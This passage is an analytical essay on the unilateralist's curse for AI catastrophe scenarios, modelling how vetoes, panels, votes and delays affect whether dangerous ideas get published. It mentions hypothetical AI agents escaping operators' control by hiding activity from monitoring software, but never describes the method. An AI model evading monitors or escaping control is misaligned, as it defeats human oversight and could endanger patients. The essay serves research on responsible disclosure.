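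A funder or employer who can forbid release may have the most power. Within one employer, a manager, a lawyer and a press officer may each be able to veto release. If all five people with an idea work for the same company, a single refusal stops all five from publishing. If they work for different companies, the idea comes out as soon as one company allows it, and the original curse returns. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about national laws. If everyone defers to their own country's law on a matter that affects the whole world, the most permissive country decides.

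If a company blocks a scenario because the scenario is embarrassing, it isn't trying to estimate the common good, so asking it to correct for the possibility that it is the most pessimistic judge won't help.

### When nobody writes the scenario

A funder who declines to pay for a scenario hasn't blocked it, because the author can look for money elsewhere. A useful scenario can still go unfunded and unwritten without anyone blocking it, because people may all agree that it would do good but each leave the work to someone else.

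Suppose five people all know that a scenario would be worth twice the effort of writing it, and that one version is enough. They can't communicate, so each writes it with the same probability. The group does best when the effort of writing equals the scenario's value multiplied by the chance that none of the other four writes it, so that chance must be one half. Each person then holds back 84 per cent of the time (the fourth root of 0.5), and nobody writes the scenario 42 per cent of the time. With two people, nobody writes it 25 per cent of the time.

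Nobody in this example misjudges anything, so changing the threshold for publishing won't help. An agreement about who will do the work would help, as would a payment that makes it less of a sacrifice. The prizes the *AI 2027* team planned for rival scenarios could serve as such a payment. Most of the reasons Christiano suggested in 2021 for the shortage of concrete stories, such as the time they take to write, also concern effort and reward. A shortage of scenarios is therefore not in itself evidence that people are blocking them.

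### What withholding may lose

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) give the most direct argument for making such stories explicit. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and offer five kinds of answer to people who hear warnings of extinction and ask, "But how?" The killing might be an unintended result of industrial progress, or a state, an institution, a small group of individuals or an AI system might kill intentionally. They illustrate each possibility with a short story.

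In the story about states, governments give fleets of drones fixed rules for responding when a rival crosses a line. Leaders tighten the rules to look tough. One violation then sets off an automatic counterattack, which crosses another line, and the fighting spreads until almost everyone is dead.

Critch and Tsimerman argue that preventing omnicide requires some common knowledge that it is plausible. For something to be common knowledge, everyone must believe it, know that the others believe it, and know that the others know this. Even if everyone can see that a scenario makes sense, the first person to mention it may sound like a crank. A public document makes the subject easier to raise. Large institutions also need some public support before they can take certain actions, and Critch and Tsimerman hope that explicit stories will help create it.

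Private circulation can't provide this benefit. A writer who reports a weakness in one company's software to that company can achieve nearly as much as by publishing it. But officials who have each read the same confidential scenario may still not dare to mention it to one another. Withholding therefore sacrifices more of the benefit of publishing when a scenario is meant to change what people can discuss than when it is meant to get a particular fault fixed.

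The stories also show that answering "But how?" may require little technical detail. In one, a robotics company makes a biological weapon, and the only explanation given is that it used public information and robots that could build and run laboratory equipment. A reader learns how a conflict could lead someone to use such a weapon but not how to make one. Critch and Tsimerman offer no evidence that their stories have persuaded anyone, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

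One commenter in an online discussion of AI risk found the decision harder. They complained that most writing on the subject is unpersuasive because it skips the details. They had thought of a few specific ways the world could end, but hesitated to share them in case somebody carried them out. They asked when the benefit of a more convincing case would outweigh that danger.

The person who replied to the commenter was confident that anyone able to control the first superintelligent systems would already know most of the realistic scenarios, and that 99.9999999 per cent of the possible audience would have no power to make them happen. They added that the commenter was almost certainly not the only one to have thought of these scenarios, so staying quiet would only keep the public ignorant. But if the audience is the whole world, that percentage leaves about eight people who could act, and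 for some methods of attack one is enough. The reply also covers only the people who control the most advanced AI, whereas a scenario might describe something that a much less powerful group could do.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, distinguish between kinds of potential attacker when considering whether to publish an idea. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, they probably already know an easily discovered idea or will soon find it, so publishing it helps defenders more than attackers. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, even an obvious idea may be dangerous to publicise, because many of them wouldn't think of it themselves. By this reasoning, a story in which a major government misuses its own AI is fairly safe to publish, since the government's planners could probably think of it themselves. A story about what one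 angry person could do with a widely available model needs more care.

Warnings have led people to pursue weapons even without giving them technical instructions. According to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Earlier, Japan took the international ban on biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought them useful, and began to develop them.

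But withholding information can also cause accidents. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations added a gene to the mousepox virus and found that it now killed vaccinated mice. This raised the concern that the same change might make smallpox resistant to its vaccine. The Australian government decided that publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise add such a gene to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Some experts later said the paper had been useful because it prompted work on drugs against smallpox, while others thought it should never have been published. An AI catastrophe scenario could warn developers in the same way if it describes a mistake that a well-meaning team might make.

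Trying to suppress an idea late can make matters worse. Lewis and colleagues point out that attackers can learn from a public argument about whether to release something which approaches experts consider dangerous. Censorship can also draw attention to what it is meant to hide, which is known as the Streisand effect. Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start projects on long-term risks, warns in its summary of writing on information hazards that nobody knows how common the effect is. Successful suppression leaves no public trace, so people remember the failures. Still, a reviewer who finds a problem after a draft has reached hundreds of people should consider whether a veto would draw more attention to the dangerous passage than leaving it alone.

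### Whether the writer can wait

Spoiling mirrors the original curse in its probabilities but not always in its consequences. Nobody can recall a text once it has spread, but a writer can usually release a withheld one later, so a one-year veto does less damage than a permanent one.

Suppose the panel of five judges the scenario worth +1 afresh every year. The scenario has a 93.5 per cent chance of passing within five attempts, while a scenario worth −1 has about a 0.05 per cent chance. If the good scenario loses a tenth of its value with each year of delay, the world gets 88 per cent of the original value on average. If it loses half its value each year, the world gets 59 per cent. If a rejection at the first attempt were permanent, the world would get 42 per cent. The figures for repeated review are optimistic, because real reviewers tend to repeat their earlier judgements.

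A lone writer can make a similar calculation. Suppose publication will do either good or an equal amount of harm, and the writer thinks the probability of good is p. Waiting a year would reveal which, but would lose a share c of the benefit. Publishing now is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Waiting is worth p(1 − c), because the writer will then publish only if publication would do good. Publishing now is therefore better only if p is greater than 1/(1 + c).

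If a year's delay would lose only 10 per cent of the benefit, the writer should be at least 91 per cent confident before publishing now. If it would lose half, the required confidence falls to 67 per cent. If it would lose all of it, 50 per cent is enough, which is the ordinary rule for someone who can't wait. So irreversibility favours withholding only to the extent that the text will still be useful later. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for a general account of how a company might lose control of its AI, which may still be useful in a year, than for a scenario meant to influence a vote next month, which won't be.

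Delay can also make a warning less useful, because other people's decisions are hard to undo. A commenter in a debate about information hazards gave the example of the programming language C, which lets careless programmers create security holes. Someone who foresaw the danger early could have tried to persuade the language's designers to make it safer. Once a huge amount of software depended on C, the same warning would have helped much less. Similarly, a scenario about a risky way of building AI might be most useful before companies have invested in that method.

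Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about how hazardous something is should usually make people more cautious, because underestimating a hazard tends to have worse consequences than overestimating it. The argument is persuasive for a weapon recipe, whose benefits are limited, but less persuasive for a scenario that might help prevent the death of nearly everyone, because underestimating that benefit could also be disastrous.

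Waiting is useful only if the writer or somebody else learns something in the meantime. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no antidote was available. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited how many groups could work on an antidote or check how dangerous the toxin was. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

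## Consultation before publication

A writer who decides to wait can use the time to ask other people about the draft. The writer may ask how to improve it, ask whether to publish it at all, or let others decide and promise beforehand to accept the result. People call all three consultation, but feedback on how to improve the draft does nothing about the curse.

Suppose twenty readers correct the dates in an AI catastrophe scenario and tighten its dialogue. The author still decides alone whether to publish, and if the story contains a dangerous idea, the improved version may spread it to more people. A reader may volunteer a warning, but if the author asks whether the third chapter drags, most will answer only that question.

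Advice helps to the extent that the author acts on it. If five people have the same idea, worth −1, and each relies only on their own estimate of its value, at least one publishes it 57.8 per cent of the time. If they exchange estimates, and each gives half the weight to their own and half to the average of the other four, the chance that someone publishes falls to about 12 per cent. If they all use the average of the five estimates, the chance is 1.3 per cent.

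A binding decision takes away the author's power to publish alone, so it can work even if the author remains unconvinced. But it also gives other people the power to make a mistake, and if each of them can block the draft, good scenarios will often go unpublished.

### Pooling, voting, deferring and imagining a vote

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways for a group to decide, and scenario writers could turn each into a procedure. The simplest is to pool information. Writers who have had the same idea could each write down how much good or harm they expect from publishing it, and why, then compare their answers. Sometimes a single fact will settle the matter, for instance if one of them knows that the company concerned has already fixed the weakness. They can often discuss the consequences without describing the method.

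People who consult each other before publishing may still disagree afterward. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that ideally rational people with the same starting assumptions can't disagree once their conclusions are common knowledge, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people start from the same assumptions.

If discussion fails, the writers can vote. Each of five independent, unbiased judges wrongly favours publishing a scenario worth −1 in 15.9 per cent of cases. A majority approves it only if at least three make that mistake, which happens 3.1 per cent of the time. A majority wrongly rejects a scenario worth +1 equally rarely. Averaging the estimates does a little better because it takes account of their size. However, averaging is easier to manipulate than voting, because one writer can shift the average as far as they like by reporting an extreme figure.

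Writers could also defer to an existing body. In 2003, after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information especially open to misuse and to seek outside advice on whether to publish those papers. The agreement had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may have helped to counter the unilateralist's curse. If one journal rejects a paper, the researcher can normally submit it to another, so the most permissive editor decides whether it is published unless the journals act together. Most scenario writers can post their work to a website, so they have no such editors to rely on.

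Where no suitable body exists, people can create their own procedure. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the research. Scenario writers might manage a similar moratorium on a narrow category of material, such as unpublished ways for an AI to evade monitoring. It would be harder to sustain because writing a scenario, unlike recombinant DNA research, doesn't require a laboratory.

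When people can't communicate, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each imagine a vote and act only if they think a majority would approve. This works if they can predict one another well. Suppose each of five writers misjudges the majority's view one time in ten, independently of the others. An idea worth −1 is then published 43 per cent of the time, because one writer who wrongly imagines a favourable vote is enough to publish it. With a real vote, it would be published 3.1 per cent of the time.

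To imagine a vote, a writer also needs to know something about what the others think. If good and harmful ideas are equally common and the writer's own estimate is the only evidence, the best guess is that most of the others agree with the writer, so imagining a vote doesn't change the decision. Reading how colleagues reacted to a similar disclosure would make the imagined vote more useful.

### Choosing readers who differ

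If five judges have no common bias, their majority errs only 3.1 per cent of the time. Suppose that all five overestimate the value of scenarios by 1, as people who have spent years warning about AI might. Each judge then approves a scenario worth −1 half the time, and so does the majority. The table compares this panel with some mixed ones.

| Panel of five | Wrongly approves a scenario worth −1 | Wrongly rejects a scenario worth +1 |
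|---|---|---|
| All unbiased | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All overestimate by 1 | 50.0% | 0.01% |
| Three overestimate by 1, two unbiased | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| Three overestimate by 1, two underestimate by 1 | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| Two overestimate by 1, two underestimate by 1, one unbiased | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Adding more people with the same bias would not change the 50 per cent figure, but replacing two of the five cuts it by half or more. Two replacements who lean the other way protect against a harmful scenario better than two with no bias, and an evenly divided panel does nearly as well as an unbiased one. This is useful because it is often easy to tell which way a reader leans but hard to measure how strongly.

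Friends are a poor choice for reviewing a text before publication, because they may share the author's opinions or may dislike giving bad news. In an online discussion of information hazards, one writer described showing a text to friends, who thought it was good and harmless. The writer then showed it to strangers, who had the opposite reaction.

Bostrom and colleagues also point out that it is hard to decide who should get a vote. The people able to take the step are the easiest to identify, but a vote among them leans towards publication because it leaves out anyone who could have been in that position but stopped after judging the step a bad idea. A scenario writer, for example, might have noticed the same weakness years ago and decided never to develop it into a story.

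There is also a moral argument for including everyone the decision affects. For a story about a worldwide catastrophe, that means everyone alive, so in practice a panel could include only one or two people who would have to deal with the consequences.

People who won't accept the result of a vote perhaps shouldn't take part in it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out the same geoengineering project. Four agree to accept a majority decision, while the fifth wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. It seems unfair for the fifth to influence the others without giving up anything itself. The same applies to a writer who wants a say over other people's drafts but won't submit their own.

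### How scenario writers consult now

*AI 2027* received an unusually large amount of feedback. Its introduction mentions about 25 tabletop exercises, in which a group plays out how events might unfold, and comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page instead lists more than a dozen exercises and hundreds of reviewers. Each exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Past participants include researchers at the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists.

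The team has publicly described getting feedback on the scenario, but neither the introduction nor the *About Us* page mentions asking anyone whether it should be published. Some reviewers may have raised the question unprompted, or the team may have asked them privately.

Some reviewers were sceptics, including Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience. A member of the team later said that Marcus had read a draft and liked it. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Marcus publicly dismissed the scenario as fiction and called several of its conclusions "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". He could have liked the draft and still rejected its conclusions, but neither reaction shows whether he thought publishing it would do good. A long list of reviewers is therefore no evidence that they approved of publication.

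Saffron Huang asked why the team hadn't waited to release the scenario together with its recommendations, but only after it was published. Even before release, a late objection can be hard to act on. One of the co-authors has explained that the story is set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. His forecast later moved to 2028, but changing the nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. A team that is reluctant to make a change like that will surely be even more reluctant to abandon its scenario.

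It is safer to wait until after publication for feedback than for advice. AI Futures Project announced its next big scenario in *AI 2040* in July 2026, and said it would respond to comments and critiques now that the work was out. One reader soon pointed out that the scenario didn't consider the US government taking over the AI companies. Another spotted an apparent slip in a footnote about economic growth, which the team can correct at any time.

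Some scenario writers regularly critique one another's drafts. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, developed a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025 with feedback from an independent group of experts. Its researchers also took part in the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group founded by the research organisation Convergence Analysis, where they regularly met researchers from civil society organisations to share ideas and critique each other's scenarios.

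The network may be the closest thing scenario writers have to a standing panel, since its members see drafts early and know the subject. But CFG describes criticism of the scenarios' content and mentions no role in deciding whether to publish them. In its own selection process, CFG narrowed the 512 possible combinations of nine yes-or-no factors to about ten types of scenario. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, but didn't list danger to the public as a reason. Elsewhere, CFG cites the curse as an argument for an international agreement on AI development.

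Nobody appears to have publicly proposed that scenario writers decide together which scenarios to release. The nearest suggestion came from a climate researcher who was worried about readers' mental health. In an online discussion of *AI 2027*, the researcher said that writers might have to persuade a group of experts, including critics of short AI timelines, to vouch for the rigour of a scenario meant for wide publicity before releasing it.

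A member of the team liked the idea of publishing sceptics' critiques alongside a scenario, but didn't see how the sceptics' approval would help distressed readers, since it would make the scenario harder to dismiss. Reviewing for rigour also has a more general problem, because a panel that checks only for accuracy would have no reason to reject an accurate account of how to evade a safeguard.

### A committee for dangerous details

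*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes that safety researchers publish their methods and data by default but be allowed to withhold material that would help someone do harm. Each restriction needs approval from a committee that includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the subject. A formal body with standing members and recorded minutes replaces this committee for claims that people will use to justify deploying an AI system.

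The committee completes and signs a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
- how plausible the harm is and how large;
- whether measures such as removing details or controlling access would reduce it;
- how much the researchers will disclose;
- when, or under what condition, the committee will reconsider.

A missing part is itself a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log records the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the names of the members who signed. People can challenge the restriction, the choice of committee members or a failure to lift the restriction on time. At least half the members of the second committee must be new.

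This committee guards mainly against excessive secrecy. A researcher who wants to publish everything never has to submit anything to it, so it does little to stop the most optimistic person from disclosing a dangerous idea. To deal with the curse, scenario writers would need to submit plans to publish as well as plans to withhold.

Navaie also gives no voting rule for the committee. If all three members had to sign before the author could withhold anything, any one of them could force its release, and three unbiased members would release material worth −1 in 40.4 per cent of cases. Under majority voting, they would release it in 6.8 per cent of cases.

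The five-part form would suit scenarios well because it makes people describe a particular harm. The log would suit them less well, because an attacker could learn where to look from a note that an author had removed a chapter on a flaw in hospital software. Navaie asks for only minimal details, but for a story even the category may reveal too much until someone has fixed the flaw.

Researchers have tested little of this. Navaie reports an audit of eight papers, but it tested a scoring scheme for research practices rather than the committee. In a separate pilot, none of ten papers on AI alignment cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but the result suggests that asking for outside judgement would be new to many authors.

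The proposal's alternatives to publishing or withholding everything are more immediately useful. Navaie lists four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with sensitive details removed, access for vetted people, and delayed release. In an earlier paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) divided the choice into what to release, when, and to whom. They observe that researchers don't run a media campaign for every paper. A scenario author can likewise publish without seeking interviews, which limits the effect of a story that works by persuasion.

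Whittlestone and Ovadya also want restrictions to come from a legitimate process, so that laboratories can't use misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. When OpenAI initially held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, one prominent critic suggested that the decision was either futile or a way to create hype. A scenario author who announces that a chapter is too dangerous to print could expect the same suspicion.

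### A procedure for one draft

Suppose a writer has outlined a story in which AI agents that manage supplies for a group of hospitals gradually escape their operators' control. The writer invented the plot, and most of the ideas are already public. But one chapter depends on a particular way for the agents to hide their activity from monitoring software, and the writer can't find it described anywhere. The illustrative procedure below combines features of the designs above, and its figures come from the same model as before.

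The writer consults others at the outline stage, when changing the story is still cheap. Only the chapter about monitoring needs a decision, and the rest can go out for ordinary feedback. A coordinator with no vote recruits five readers:

- a security specialist who can judge whether the method would work;
- someone who runs hospital systems and would have to deal with an attack;
- someone who knows how officials respond to warnings;
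- an AI safety researcher from outside the writer's circle;
- a sceptic about AI catastrophe.

The coordinator keeps a list of candidates for each of the five reader positions and picks one from each list at random. The writer can object to a reader with a conflict of interest but can't choose a replacement. It would help if at least one of the five readers had considered writing about something similar and decided against it.

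The writer agrees in advance to accept the result, but doesn't vote. Anyone who submits a chapter for release has presumably judged it worth publishing, and so would vote yes. If the writer took one of the five places, two more yes votes would be enough for a majority. The panel would then wrongly approve a chapter worth −1 in 12.1 per cent of cases instead of 3.1 per cent.

Before any discussion, each reader privately estimates how much harm the chapter could do, how much good it could do, and whether withholding it would prevent the harm. Whittlestone and Ovadya identify beliefs about risk and about the effectiveness of restrictions as separate sources of disagreement, so a single overall score could hide what the readers disagree about. The readers then see one another's answers without names, discuss them and vote privately.

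If the readers discussed the chapter before making their private estimates, one confident speaker might lead them all into the same error. If half the variance in their errors came from a shared source, a majority would wrongly approve a chapter worth −1 in 10.6 per cent of cases. Discussing the chapter after the estimates still lets someone mention a fact that the others have missed.

Each reader votes for the most open option that they think would do more good than harm. The options are the full chapter, a version that doesn't explain how the agents hide their activity, a private report to the software's makers, and nothing. The coordinator arranges the five votes from most to least open and takes the middle one. If two readers choose the full chapter, one the version without the method, one the private report and one nothing, the writer publishes the version without the method, because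 no majority wants a more open or less open option. An extreme vote has no more effect than a moderate one on the same side.

The readers vote separately on timing. They might approve the full chapter for release once the makers have fixed the flaw, and set a date to reconsider it even if the makers have done nothing.

Taking the middle vote is a form of majority rule. It suits material that is as likely to do good as harm, provided that publishing harmful material is as bad a mistake as withholding beneficial material. A panel could also require more or fewer votes for release.

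| Votes needed out of five | Wrongly approves a chapter worth −1 | Wrongly rejects a chapter worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% |

If good and harmful chapters are equally common, requiring four votes instead of three makes sense only when a wrongful release is more than about five times as bad as a wrongful rejection. That may well be true for a chapter that describes a working way to evade monitoring, but it is hard to believe for a job market forecast. The coordinator should set the number of votes required before anyone reads the draft, so that nobody can pick the rule that favours their own opinion. With a four-vote rule, the coordinator takes the fourth most open choice instead of the third.

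The readers have three weeks to reply. If missing replies counted as votes against, busy people would block drafts by accident. If two readers didn't reply, the other three would all have to approve, and a chapter worth +1 would fail 40.4 per cent of the time. If only the three replies counted, a majority vote would wrongly reject it only 6.8 per cent of the time. The coordinator therefore ignores missing votes as long as at least three readers reply. If fewer than three reply, the coordinator looks for substitutes once. If there are still too few, the writer decides alone, with a higher threshold.

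The writer can appeal once, with a revised chapter or new information, and at least half the members of the appeal panel must be new. With unlimited appeals, a writer could keep appealing until a panel approved the chapter. A chapter worth −1 would have a 14.6 per cent chance of approval by at least one of five independent panels. A reader who believes the panel has approved something dangerous has the same right to one appeal before publication.

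The result binds only this writer, though others may have the same idea. Consultation can help even if these writers never find one another. Suppose five writers each submit the idea to a separate panel of five if their own estimate is favourable. An idea worth −1 then has a 2.4 per cent chance of being published, while an idea worth +1 is still published more than 99.9 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the panels judge independently. Real panels would share some members and reading, so they would do worse.

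### Leaks, capture and disobedience

Each additional reader could leak the chapter. If each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of a leak is 9.6 per cent with five readers and 87 per cent with a hundred. A review as large as the one for *AI 2027* is therefore unsuitable for anything secret, and the hospital writer should cut the method from every copy sent out for general feedback.

Showing the chapter to five readers may still be worth the risk. Suppose the chapter is worth −1 and the writer would otherwise have published it. Consulting the panel reduces the chance that it gets out from 100 per cent to about 12 per cent, counting both leaks and mistaken votes. A writer who is already inclined to keep the chapter private has much less reason to circulate it.

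The coordinator could reduce the risk by showing the method only to the security specialist, who would tell the others how well it works and how hard it would be to fix. But the other four would then depend on one person's technical judgement, and their errors would no longer be independent. Reducing the risk is probably worth that loss of independence when the method could kill many people.

One school of thought could also dominate the panel. People who already worry about AI risk are the most likely to volunteer, and drawing lots among volunteers reproduces their bias. Reserving places for people with other views helps, if they take the question seriously. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy might approve anything as harmless or reject anything as scaremongering. The coordinator could ask candidates beforehand for one text they would publish and one they would withhold, and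 pass over anyone who can't supply both.

A company could also capture the panel by getting its staff onto it and having them object to stories that make the company look bad. Navaie's form offers some protection because an objector has to explain who could misuse the chapter and how, so damage to a company's reputation wouldn't qualify as grounds for an objection.

The form also makes it a little harder to say no. A reader who approves a harmful chapter may share the blame for it, while few people will hear about a good chapter that a reader stopped. If the risk of blame leads all five readers to lower their valuations by 1, the panel rejects a chapter worth +1 half the time. A single reader who always votes no does less damage, raising the chance of wrongful rejection from 3.1 to 12.1 per cent.

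Navaie expects that naming committee members will make them reason more carefully. It might also make them more timid, since critics can trace a disaster back to the people who allowed publication. Naming the panel without revealing individual votes would be a compromise. The coordinator could also tell the readers a year later whether anyone else had published an idea they rejected, and what happened as a result, so that they learn something about the downsides of rejecting ideas.

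Writers can still ignore the panel's decision. If they disregard half of the rejections they receive, a chapter worth −1 that goes to a panel still gets published about 52 per cent of the time. Publicly condemning an author who breaks a promise to abide by the vote would draw attention to the chapter. It would be better for people whose help the writer needs, such as a funder, a co-author or the owner of a website, to agree before the vote to support only a version that the panel approves. They would be bound by the panel's decision too, so none of them would gain a personal veto. A writer who needs nobody's help can still publish alone, but as with a raised threshold, a few holdouts reduce the benefit of other people's restraint without eliminating it.
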